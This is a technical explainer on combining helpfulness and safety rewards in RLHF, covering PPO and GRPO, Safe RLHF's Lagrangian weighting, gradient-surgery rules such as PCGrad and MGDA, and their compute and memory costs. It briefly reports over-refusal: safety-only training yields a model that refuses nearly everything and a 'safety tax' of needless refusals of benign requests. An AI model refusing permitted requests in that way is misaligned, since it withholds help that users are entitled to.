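# Gradient surgery and conflict-averse updates in multi-reward RLHF of language models

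## Two reward models, one policy, and conflicting gradients

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers usually want several things from those answers, above all that they help the user and do no harm, and many developers train a separate reward model to score each. They commonly add the two scores with fixed weights and train on the total. Gradient surgery and related methods instead compute how each score alone would change the language model's parameters, then combine the two changes by a rule that depends on their directions and sizes. Most of these rules (PCGrad, GradNorm, MGDA and CAGrad are the best known) came from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once.

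### Training on a single reward

In RLHF the language model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Before touching the policy, developers train a reward model. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second language model, refitted so that it outputs one number $r(x,y)$, learns to predict their choices. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model,

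$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The training loss for an ordinary reward model depends only on the difference between two scores. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no meaningful zero.

The policy then trains to raise its expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ over sampled prompts and responses. Developers subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the model it started from. This keeps the policy from drifting far away to exploit errors in the reward model. For the reward itself, the gradient is

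$$g = \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which a response scored above a baseline. A step along $g$ makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without changing its expected value.

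Sampling is expensive, so developers typically take between one and four steps on each batch of responses. After the first step the policy no longer matches the one that produced the batch. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) handles this with the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's new probability to its old one, and maximises the clipped surrogate

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

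With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as before, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. PPO gets its advantages from a value network, an additional copy of the language model that predicts future reward at each token.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs less memory. It keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses that score 2, 4, 4 and 6 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.

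### Why helpfulness and safety get separate models

Early RLHF used one reward model for everything, which causes problems starting at annotation. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully, while another refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator who has to pick a single winner must decide alone how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and annotators will weigh them differently.

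Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, after marking each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, a modest gain over the 61.65% for a single combined ranking. The gap was larger in the researchers' own spot checks, where they approved at least 90% of the separate labels and under 80% of the combined ones.

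The two sets of rankings produce two models. The helpfulness model is a plain Bradley–Terry reward model. The safety model is a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Its training loss has an extra term that pushes the cost above zero for responses marked unsafe and below zero for the rest, which gives the cost scale a fixed zero that a reward model lacks. Below, $r_1$ is the helpfulness reward and $r_2$ is the safety reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed so that higher is better for both. $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected values of these rewards under the policy, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of $J_1$ and $J_2$.

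Researchers still used this arrangement in 2026. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained against a reward model and a cost model of the Safe RLHF type, and *GD²PO* (2026) used helpfulness and safety models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset that labels the two qualities separately.

Training a model only for helpfulness can make it less safe, and training it only for safety can make it less helpful. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B with one reward at a time. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the starting model scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone changed these scores to 9.52 and −11.77, and the share of harmless responses fell from 69% to 39%. Training on safety alone gave scores of −7.21 and 13.05, with over 99% of responses harmless.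 A model that refused nearly everything would score much like the safety-trained model. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem, a "safety tax" in which training against harmful requests also makes the model needlessly refuse benign ones.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that act as agents. Across its training configurations, changes in safety and changes in helpfulness had a negative linear correlation with an $R^2$ of 0.77, and no trained model was both safe and helpful. The experiments used direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, on four source models well behind the state of the art. They also compared finished models, so they do not show how the two gradients that surgery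 methods act on relate at any particular step of training.

### Adding the rewards, with fixed or moving weights

The simplest way to train one policy on two rewards is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation or MORLHF:

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y).$$

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call this the dominant practical workaround, and object that its weights are sensitive to the scales of the rewards and need retuning for each task. Its gradient is easy to work out, because expectations and derivatives are both linear:

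$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2] = w_1 \nabla_\theta J_1 + w_2 \nabla_\theta J_2 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2.$$

A weighted sum of rewards is already a rule for combining gradients, with coefficients that the developer fixes before training starts. It saves compute because one backward pass yields the total gradient without computing $g_1$ and $g_2$ separately.

The identity is exact for the plain policy gradient but does not hold exactly once rewards are normalised. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, which differs from group to group, so each prompt's contribution is scaled differently. GDPO, a variant that Liang and colleagues use as a baseline, normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so a reward's effective weight depends on how widely its scores spread among the responses to that prompt.

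Clipping can also make the gradient of the combined objective differ from the sum of the separate reward gradients. Suppose a token's ratio has reached 1.3, and its advantage is +2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety. The combined advantage is +1, so the gradient is zero because the ratio is above the upper clipping limit of 1.2. With a separate surrogate for each reward, the helpfulness gradient is zero, but the safety gradient still lowers the token's probability. This discrepancy is absent on the first step after sampling, when every ratio equals 1.

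Safe RLHF replaces the fixed weight with one that moves during training. Dai and colleagues would ideally have required every response to have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning offers no practical way to guarantee that, they constrained the average: maximise $J_1$ subject to $J_C \le 0$, where $J_C$ is the expected cost plus a constant $d$ that sets how strict the limit is. The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty with a multiplier $\lambda$,

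$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_1(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big],$$

and training alternates between two updates. Leaving aside the KL and pretraining terms, the policy moves along

$$\frac{g_1 + \lambda g_2}{1+\lambda},$$

and the multiplier follows $\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda J_C$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and a moving average of recent costs stands in for $J_C$. While the policy is too harmful on average, $\lambda$ grows and safety counts for more in the next step. Once the policy meets the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and helpfulness takes over again.

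To test whether adjusting the weight during training helps, Dai and colleagues also trained with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and the three highest favoured one objective at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations. Seven values spread over four orders of magnitude make a coarse search, so the experiment doesn't show how a properly tuned weighted sum would perform.

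Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that human annotators judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. But each round used new preference data and newly trained reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. The results therefore reflect the whole pipeline, not just the Lagrangian step. When Li and colleagues ran Safe RLHF on Mistral-7B, helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 2.33 to 5.02, while harmlessness rose only from 1.78 to 1.83.

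Later work has challenged the constraint in several ways. An average can satisfy the limit while individual responses break it, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors with stricter requirements, including HC-RLHF, which requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes the reliance on two learned models, because errors in either one directly affect the policy. That objection applies equally to every method that trains on two reward models, including gradient surgery. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that training may pass through unsafe policies before reaching a safe one.

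$\lambda$ responds to the average cost, not to the angle between $g_1$ and $g_2$. If the policy is comfortably within the limit, Safe RLHF will therefore accept a step that lowers safety. This is intended, because the constraint only requires the policy to be safe enough. Several of the gradient methods instead start from the requirement that a single update should not improve one objective while worsening the other.

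### When the two gradients conflict

A small step of size $\eta$ along a direction $v$ changes objective $J_i$ by about $\eta\, g_i^\top v$. The sign of that inner product therefore decides whether the step helps or hurts the objective, at least to first order. Two per-reward gradients conflict when $g_1^\top g_2 < 0$, or equivalently when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, use this definition, and it has become the usual one. A common improvement direction is a $v$ with a positive inner product with both gradients. (The optimisation literature minimises losses and so calls it a common descent direction.)

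A policy with only two parameters is enough to show how these ideas fit together. Let

$$g_1 = (4, -6) \ \text{for helpfulness}, \qquad g_2 = (1, 2) \ \text{for safety}.$$

The inner product of the helpfulness gradient $g_1 = (4, -6)$ and the safety gradient $g_2 = (1, 2)$ is $4 \cdot 1 + (-6) \cdot 2 = -8$. Their lengths are about 7.21 and 2.24, so the cosine between them is about −0.50, and they conflict because it is negative. Their sum is $(5, -4)$, which has an inner product of 44 with $g_1$ and −3 with $g_2$. A step along the sum therefore raises helpfulness a good deal and lowers safety a little.

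Halving the helpfulness gradient to $(2, -3)$ leaves the cosine between the gradients unchanged, so they conflict exactly as much as before. But the sum is now $(3, -1)$, which has an inner product of 9 with the new $g_1$ and 1 with $g_2$, so both objectives improve. In general, $g_2^\top(g_1 + g_2) = \|g_2\|^2 + g_1^\top g_2$, so the sum lowers safety only when the part of $g_1$ that points against $g_2$ is longer than $g_2$ itself. The length of that part was about 3.6 in the first case and is 1.8 in the second, while the length of $g_2$ is 2.24 in both.

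Yu and colleagues state that conflict is not harmful on its own. Following the summed gradient is the correct way to increase the summed objective, and in the first case the total does rise, by 44 − 3 = 41 per unit of step size. Whether the loss of 3 counts as damage depends on whether the developer actually wanted to maximize the total. They hypothesize that conflict causes trouble when it coincides with a large difference in gradient length and with high curvature. When the slopes change quickly along the step, the first-order estimate overstates the gain on the dominant objective and understates the loss on the other.

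With the first pair of gradients, a small step can improve both objectives. The direction $(1, 0)$, which changes only the first parameter, has inner products of 4 and 1 with the two gradients. Two non-zero gradients always have a common improvement direction unless they point in exactly opposite directions. If both are scaled to length 1, their sum has an inner product of $1 + \cos\phi$ with each, where $\phi$ is the angle between them. This is positive whenever $\cos\phi > -1$.

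A parameter setting with no common improvement direction is a Pareto stationary point. With two objectives, this means that the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or that at least one of them is zero. Pareto stationarity is the local counterpart of Pareto optimality. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. A setting that nothing dominates is Pareto optimal, and the outcomes of all such settings make up the Pareto front. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, as Li and colleagues note, but a stationary point need not be optimal, so a method that stops at one may be well short of the front.

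A weighted sum of the gradients can also improve both objectives if the weights suit the current gradients. In the first case, $g_1 + \lambda g_2$ does so for any $\lambda$ between 1.6 and 6.5. In the second, where $g_1$ is halved, the range is 0.8 to 3.25. A fixed weight of 5 therefore works in the first case but lowers helpfulness in the second, while a weight of 1 lowers safety in the first case but works in the second. A weight of 2 happens to work in both.

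## Computing a separate gradient for each reward, and its cost

Choosing weights that fit the current gradients requires computing $g_1$ and $g_2$ separately, which ordinary training never does. Gradient methods therefore change the inner loop of training, and nearly all of their overhead comes from that change.

### One training step

Fang and colleagues set out the whole procedure for their method, ORPG, which they ran on all the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. With helpfulness and safety as the two rewards, a training step runs as follows:

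1. The current policy samples four responses to each of 512 prompts. Both rewards use the same responses.
2. The helpfulness model and the cost model each score every response.
3. The trainer turns each set of scores into its own advantages, $A_1$ and $A_2$.
4. For a minibatch of 128 prompts, the trainer builds two clipped surrogates, one from each set of advantages.
5. A backward pass through each surrogate gives $g_1$ and $g_2$. If there is a KL penalty, another backward pass gives its gradient, $g_K$.
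6. The chosen rule combines $g_1$ and $g_2$ into one vector, and the trainer subtracts $\beta g_K$.
7. If the result is longer than 1, the trainer shrinks it to length 1 (gradient clipping). The optimiser, AdamW, then updates the parameters.

Steps 4 to 7 repeat until the trainer has used all 512 prompts, which takes four updates.

The way the trainer scales the advantages in step 3 affects how long the two gradients are relative to each other. ORPG first subtracts the group mean from each reward's scores, giving centred scores $B_1$ and $B_2$. It then divides both by the same number:

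$$A_i = \frac{B_i - \mathrm{mean}(B_i)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(B_1 + B_2) + 10^{-8}}}.$$

A reward whose scores barely differ between responses therefore keeps small advantages and a short gradient. Because the denominator is shared, $A_1 + A_2$ is also the normalised advantage of the summed reward. While every probability ratio is still 1, $g_1 + g_2$ equals the gradient from an equally weighted sum with the same normalisation. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation would instead make the two gradients more similar in length before they are combined.

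Fang and colleagues keep the KL term out of both surrogates. If each gradient contained it, the inner product between them would become

$$g_1^\top g_2 \;-\; \beta\, g_K^\top (g_1 + g_2) \;+\; \beta^2 \|g_K\|^2.$$

The last two terms are unrelated to whether helpfulness and safety disagree, but they can hide a conflict or create one. Li and colleagues nevertheless put the KL penalty inside each reward. Their two weights add up to 1, so the penalty counts once in the final update. PCGrad's weights add up to more than 2 during a conflict, so the penalty would count more than twice.

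The trainer has to clip gradients after combining them. Clipping $g_1$ and $g_2$ first would scale both to length 1 whenever both exceeded the limit, which would remove the difference in size between them before the combination rule was applied.

#### What changes with PPO

GRPO needs no new components for a second reward, but PPO needs a second value estimate, because a value network trained on the total reward cannot supply two separate advantages. For each reward, Li and colleagues estimate an advantage and build a clipped loss. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) attaches one value head per reward to the language model. Each head is a two-layer network as wide as the model's hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which has a width of 4,096, each head has about 17 million parameters, or 0.25% of the model. A full value network for the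 second reward would add another 7 billion.

When the value heads share layers with the policy, their losses also send gradients into the policy's parameters unless the trainer blocks them. These gradients have to stay out of $g_1$ and $g_2$, or the conflict test will partly measure disagreement between the two value predictions.

#### Clipping before or after combining

Clipping each reward separately is stricter than clipping their total, as the earlier example of a token past the upper limit showed. In general, such a token contributes in proportion to

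$$\min(A_1 + A_2,\, 0) \quad \text{if the trainer adds the rewards first,}$$
$$\min(A_1, 0) + \min(A_2, 0) \quad \text{if it clips them separately.}$$

Separate clipping therefore never pulls a token back less strongly than combined clipping. It pulls harder whenever the two rewards disagree about a token that has already moved too far. The same holds below the lower limit with the signs reversed. (ORPG sets its upper limit at 1.28, and it also ignores a token with a negative advantage once its ratio passes 3.)

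This difference causes trouble for methods that compute weights from gradients but then apply them to rewards. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed a gradient for each reward, derived weights from the gradients' inner products, and trained on the reweighted total. Their derivation assumes that the gradient of the total equals the weighted sum of the separate gradients, which is not true with clipping. They therefore set the clipping limit to 100, which in practice turns clipping off, and also left out the KL penalty. Training went better than with the usual limit of 0.2. ORPG can keep clipping because it applies its coefficients to the gradients themselves.

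### Three numbers decide the weights

The vectors $g_1$ and $g_2$ have billions of entries, but the combination rules need only three numbers from them. Two are the squared lengths of the gradients, $a$ for helpfulness and $b$ for safety, and the third is their inner product, $d$. Together they form the Gram matrix,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} a & d \\ d & b \end{pmatrix}.$$

To first order, an update of the form $v = \omega_1 g_1 + \omega_2 g_2$ changes helpfulness by $g_1^\top v = \omega_1 a + \omega_2 d$ and safety by $g_2^\top v = \omega_1 d + \omega_2 b$, per unit of step size. Its squared length is $\omega_1^2 a + 2\omega_1\omega_2 d + \omega_2^2 b$. A rule that chooses $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ based on how much each objective improves, or on the length of the update, therefore needs only $a$, $b$ and $d$.

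*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines three methods that fit this pattern. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. CAGrad maximizes the worst-case alignment with the gradients while staying within a limited distance of their average. For two rewards, the coefficients are as follows.

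| Rule | Coefficients on $g_1$ and $g_2$ |
| --- | --- |
| PCGrad | 1 and 1 if $d \ge 0$; otherwise $1 - d/a$ and $1 - d/b$ |
| GradNorm | Weights adjusted using $\sqrt{a}$, $\sqrt{b}$ and a record of each objective's progress |
| MGDA | $\frac{b-d}{a+b-2d}$ and $\frac{a-d}{a+b-2d}$, each kept between 0 and 1 |
| CAGrad | $\frac12 + \mu w_1$ and $\frac12 + \mu w_2$, where a one-variable search over $a$, $b$ and $d$ gives $\mu$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ |

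GradNorm is a partial exception because it also requires a measure of how far training has progressed on each objective, which adds one number per reward.

The earlier example, with $g_1 = (4,-6)$ and $g_2 = (1,2)$, has $a = 52$, $b = 5$ and $d = -8$. PCGrad gives coefficients of 1.15 and 2.6, so safety gets 2.25 times the weight of helpfulness. MGDA gives 0.18 and 0.82, a ratio of 4.6. After the helpfulness gradient halves, the ratios fall to 1.4 for PCGrad and 1.9 for MGDA. All four ratios lie within the ranges that improve both objectives.

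Each of these rules is thus a weighted sum whose weights change at every update. Fang and colleagues show formally that differentiating $\omega_1 J_1 + \omega_2 J_2 - \beta K$, where $K$ is the KL term, with the coefficients held constant gives exactly ORPG's update. At any single step, a developer who knew the right weights could get the same direction from an ordinary weighted sum, apart from the clipping difference. Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, the rules adjust the weights as the gradients change.

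*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies PCGrad separately to each attention and feed-forward block. It computes a small Gram matrix for every block, so the weights on the gradients vary across the model as well as over time.

### How much more computation

Under a standard approximation, a forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token and a backward pass takes 4, so an ordinary update takes 6. A second reward needs its own backward pass but can reuse the forward pass if the trainer keeps the activations, the intermediate values that the backward pass uses.

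When training large models, developers often discard most activations to save memory and recompute them during the backward pass, as Li and colleagues did. Each backward pass then takes 6 units of compute, because it includes another forward computation. The simplest implementation reruns everything for each reward.

| | One combined loss | Two rewards | Two rewards and a separate KL term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
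| Activations kept | 2 + 4 = 6 | 10 (1.67 times) | 14 (2.33 times) |
| Activations recomputed | 2 + 6 = 8 | 14 (1.75 times) | 20 (2.5 times) |
| Everything rerun | 6 or 8 | 12 or 16 (2 times) | 18 or 24 (3 times) |

These multipliers apply only to the policy update. The trainer generates the responses once however many rewards there are, and scoring them takes no extra time because a weighted sum also needs scores from both reward models. If the update normally takes a fraction $u$ of a step and now takes $m$ times as long, the whole step takes $1 + u(m-1)$ times as long. With $u = 0.4$ and $m = 1.75$, each step takes 30% longer. The slowdown is smaller when responses are slow to generate, because $u$ is then smaller.

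Fang and colleagues timed a run on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response within 4,000 tokens. On eight H200 GPUs, an average step took 788.9 seconds, including 474.4 for the policy update, 211.1 for generation, and 95 for computing token probabilities under the old policy and the reference policy. They warn that their timers can overlap, but the recorded parts add up to 787 seconds, so any overlap is probably small.

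The update timer covers all the backward passes together, so the time added by separating them has to be estimated. This run used a KL penalty, which ORPG differentiates separately, so each update needed three backward passes. Dividing the 474-second update time by the multipliers in the last column of the table gives 158 to 203 seconds for a single combined pass. **Using a single combined pass would therefore have saved an estimated 270 to 315 seconds per step, or about 34% to 40% of the total.** The actual saving is probably somewhat smaller, because the update time also includes the optimiser and some communication between GPUs, which would not shrink in proportion.

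Roughly half of that extra time comes from the KL term rather than from the second reward. By the same calculation, a step without a KL penalty takes 26% to 33% longer than in ordinary training, compared with 52% to 67% with one. In the helpfulness–safety runs, Fang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero and avoided the third pass.

### How much more memory

Ordinary training already stores one gradient, so keeping a separate gradient for each of two rewards means storing one more. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the extra gradient takes 14 GB in bf16, which uses two bytes per number, or 28 GB in fp32, which uses four.

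Other parts of training take up much more memory than an extra gradient. A typical mixed-precision setup holds 14 GB of bf16 weights, 14 GB of gradients and a 28 GB fp32 copy of the weights. The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every parameter, which take another 56 GB in fp32. The total is 112 GB before activations, so an extra bf16 gradient raises it by an eighth. If developers shard the training state evenly across eight GPUs, each GPU holds about 14 GB, and the extra gradient adds 1.75 GB to each, or 3.5 GB in fp32.

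Li and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients because they judged that storing full gradients for $m$ objectives would take too much memory. That concern is reasonable on a single GPU or with many objectives, but storage is not much of a problem for two rewards on a sharded setup. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives the example of running PCGrad on 136 tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, where storage is prohibitive. The gradients would take about 816 GB, more than the combined memory of eight A100 GPUs (640 GB), and each step would need 9,180 pairwise projections. With two rewards, the same model would need 12 GB for both gradients.

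#### Accumulating over micro-batches

A minibatch is usually too large to process at once, so the trainer splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. A fixed weighted sum of the reward gradients is the same whether the trainer computes it before or after this addition. PCGrad and the other rules are not linear, so their result depends on the order.

Suppose the first micro-batch gives the earlier helpfulness and safety gradients, $(4,-6)$ and $(1,2)$, which conflict, and the second gives $(2,4)$ and $(3,0)$, which do not. Summed over the whole minibatch, the gradients are $(6,-2)$ for helpfulness and $(4,2)$ for safety. Their inner product is 20, so they don't conflict and PCGrad adds them, giving $(10,0)$. If the trainer applied PCGrad to each micro-batch and then added the results, it would get about $(12.2, 2.3)$. The second parameter would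 move only because PCGrad corrected a conflict that is absent from the full minibatch.

The trainer therefore has to keep two running totals until it has processed every micro-batch. A separately differentiated KL term needs a third total, unless the trainer goes through the micro-batches again. When the data is split across GPUs, each GPU processes different responses, so the GPUs must average $g_1$ and $g_2$ separately before computing the Gram matrix. This doubles the gradient traffic between them. Each GPU can then compute its share of the inner products from the parameters it holds, and the GPUs exchange only three numbers.

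### Are these rules infeasible for large models?

MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad need about $n^2 d$ operations to combine $n$ gradients, where $d$ is the number of model parameters. He and Maghsudi argue that this is infeasible for models with billions of parameters. Their own method, PAMA, chooses weights from the advantages and needs only about $n$ operations. For 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, they estimate roughly $10^{12}$ operations for the other methods and 10 for PAMA.

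The $n^2 d$ count is correct but describes a very small part of training. With two rewards and 7 billion parameters, the three inner products take about 42 billion operations, and forming the combined gradient takes another 21 billion. A backward pass over 65,000 tokens takes

$$4 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 65{,}000 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{15}$$

operations, about 43,000 times as many as the inner products. That number of tokens is realistic: in Li and colleagues' settings, one GPU processes up to 65,536 tokens per update. He and Maghsudi's larger example comes out much the same. Ten backward passes over 65,000 tokens through a 10-billion-parameter model need about $2.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, more than 20,000 times the $10^{12}$ they worry about.

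The comparison with PAMA is also uneven, because PAMA's count of $n$ operations covers only the choice of weights. PAMA still has to run a backward pass to train the policy, and the compute for that pass grows with the size of the model. Its advantage is that it needs one backward pass rather than $n$ and stores no extra gradients. These savings are worthwhile but have little to do with $n^2 d$.

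He and Maghsudi did not test the infeasibility claim. Their MGDA baseline was an approximation that also worked from advantages, and their 7-billion-parameter run trained only small adapters on a single 48 GB GPU. Since then, Fang and colleagues have run several full-gradient rules on a 4-billion-parameter model, and Cai and colleagues have run PCGrad on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Cai and colleagues also report that the surgery adds negligible overhead when a parallel training framework shards the model across GPUs. The objectives in their experiments were different tasks, such as mathematics and chat, and each task's gradient came from its own part of the batch, so every response went through one backward pass, as in ordinary training. Their finding does not carry over to two reward models that score the same responses, such as helpfulness and safety models, because every response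 then needs two backward passes.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) breaks down the added training time for robot control. Resolving the gradients took over 99% of it, and computing a separate loss for each part of the reward took almost none. This fits the operation counts above if the resolution step includes the separate backward passes, which seems likely.

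### Shortcuts

**Last-layer gradients.** Li and colleagues compute both gradients for the last layer only, use them to choose the weights, and then run one full backward pass on the weighted loss. The output layer's gradient depends only on the final hidden states, the predicted probabilities and the advantages, so the trainer can compute it without backpropagating through the rest of the network. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), which uses output-layer gradients for a different purpose, also puts the computation they need at a small fraction of a full forward and backward pass. When training uses micro-batches, the trainer needs the last-layer gradients from all of them before it can set the weights, which requires an extra forward pass over the minibatch. The update then takes about 1.33 times as much computation as an ordinary one, still well below 1.67.

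The weights may be wrong for the rest of the model, though. The full inner product is the sum of the inner products for each layer:

$$g_1^\top g_2 = \sum_{\ell} g_1^{(\ell)\top} g_2^{(\ell)}.$$

The last layer supplies one term of this sum, and that term can have a different sign from the total. Li and colleagues prove that their update improves every objective when it uses full gradients. With last-layer gradients, the proof covers only the part of the change that comes from that layer. Cai and colleagues found that the frequency and size of conflicts varied substantially between parts of the model, which makes any single layer a doubtful proxy for the whole model. In their experiments, leaving the normalisation layers out of the surgery sharply lowered both mathematics and chat scores, although these layers contain the fewest parameters.

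Lu and colleagues compute gradients for the middle layers instead, arguing that these hold the most abstract and general patterns. This saves less computation, because the backward pass must still go through all the layers above them. If "middle" means the middle third, each partial pass takes about half the compute of a full one. With two rewards, two partial passes and the full pass for the update then take about as much compute as two full backward passes, so the only saving is memory. Lu and colleagues found that their gradient-based weighting reached its best trade-offs in 63 steps on average, against 70 for fixed weights. This shortens training only if the extra gradients make each step less than about 10% slower.

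Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its layers. For their 7-billion-parameter run, He and Maghsudi used LoRA with rank-64 matrices. If these are added to the query and value projections of each attention layer, a common choice, they contain about 34 million parameters. A gradient then takes 67 MB in bf16 rather than 14 GB, so storage is no longer a concern.

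LoRA reduces computation less, because the trainer still has to backpropagate through every layer. It saves about half of each backward pass by skipping the gradients for the frozen weights. With activations kept, one combined loss takes about 4 units of computation and two separate rewards take about 6, a ratio of 1.5. Unlike last-layer gradients, LoRA gradients cover everything that training can change, so the first-order guarantees of the gradient-surgery rules still hold. However, LoRA limits what the policy can learn, since every update must fit within the low-rank matrices. The angle between two LoRA gradients can also differ from the angle between the full gradients, so conflict rates from LoRA runs and full fine-tuning are not directly comparable.

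A trainer can compute separate gradients every ten updates, say, and reuse the resulting weights in an ordinary weighted sum in between. If the trainer keeps the activations, this takes an average of 1.07 times the computation of ordinary training. However, the gradients can change before the weights are recomputed. In the two-parameter example, MGDA gives safety 4.6 times as much weight as helpfulness. If the helpfulness gradient then halves, any ratio above 3.25 lowers helpfulness, including the old MGDA ratio. PCGrad's old ratio of 2.25 would still improve both objectives. Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by recomputing the coefficients for every minibatch.

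GRPO also lets a trainer compute both gradients with almost no approximation, usually in one backward pass per response. Every token in a response has the same advantage for a given reward, so the response contributes $A_1 s$ to the helpfulness gradient and $A_2 s$ to the safety gradient. A trainer that handles one response at a time can compute the vector $s$ once, then add $A_1 s$ and $A_2 s$ to the two running totals. A response needs a second pass only when its two advantages have opposite signs and some of its tokens lie outside the clipping range, because clipping then makes the two vectors differ. The method still has to store both gradients, and handling responses one at a time is slower than batching them, especially when they are short. PPO cannot use this method because its advantages vary from token to token.

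## Projecting out the conflicting part of a gradient (PCGrad)

PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients) removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, then adds what is left. Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for multi-task learning, and several later methods for language models build on it.

### The rule for two rewards

If $d = g_1^\top g_2$ is zero or positive, PCGrad uses the plain sum $g_1 + g_2$. If $d$ is negative, it computes

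$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{d}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2, \qquad \tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{d}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1,$$

and the update is $v = \tilde g_1 + \tilde g_2$. The projected helpfulness gradient $\tilde g_1$ is perpendicular to $g_2$, so a small step along it leaves safety unchanged. In the same way, a small step along $\tilde g_2$ leaves helpfulness unchanged.

For the earlier pair, $g_1 = (4,-6)$ and $g_2 = (1,2)$, the inner product is −8 and the squared lengths are 52 and 5. The projections are

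$$\tilde g_1 = (4,-6) + \tfrac{8}{5}(1,2) = (5.6,\,-2.8), \qquad \tilde g_2 = (1,2) + \tfrac{8}{52}(4,-6) \approx (1.62,\ 1.08),$$

and their sum is about $(7.22, -1.72)$. Per unit of step size, this update raises helpfulness by 39.2 and safety by 3.8. The plain sum raised helpfulness by 44 and lowered safety by 3.

Multiplying out the formula shows what each objective gains whenever there is a conflict:

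$$g_i^\top v = \|g_i\|^2\,(1 - \cos^2\phi).$$

A step along $g_i$ alone would gain $\|g_i\|^2$, so PCGrad gives both objectives the same fraction of what each would gain by itself. In the example, that fraction is 75%. It falls to zero as the gradients approach opposite directions. When they are exactly opposite, the PCGrad update is zero, while a plain sum would still move in the direction of the longer gradient.

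PCGrad protects safety but raises the total of the two objectives more slowly than the plain sum does. Its update is longer (7.42 against 6.40), so a fair comparison scales both to the same length. Per unit of length, the total rises by 5.8 with PCGrad and by 6.4 with the plain sum, which is the direction that raises the total fastest.

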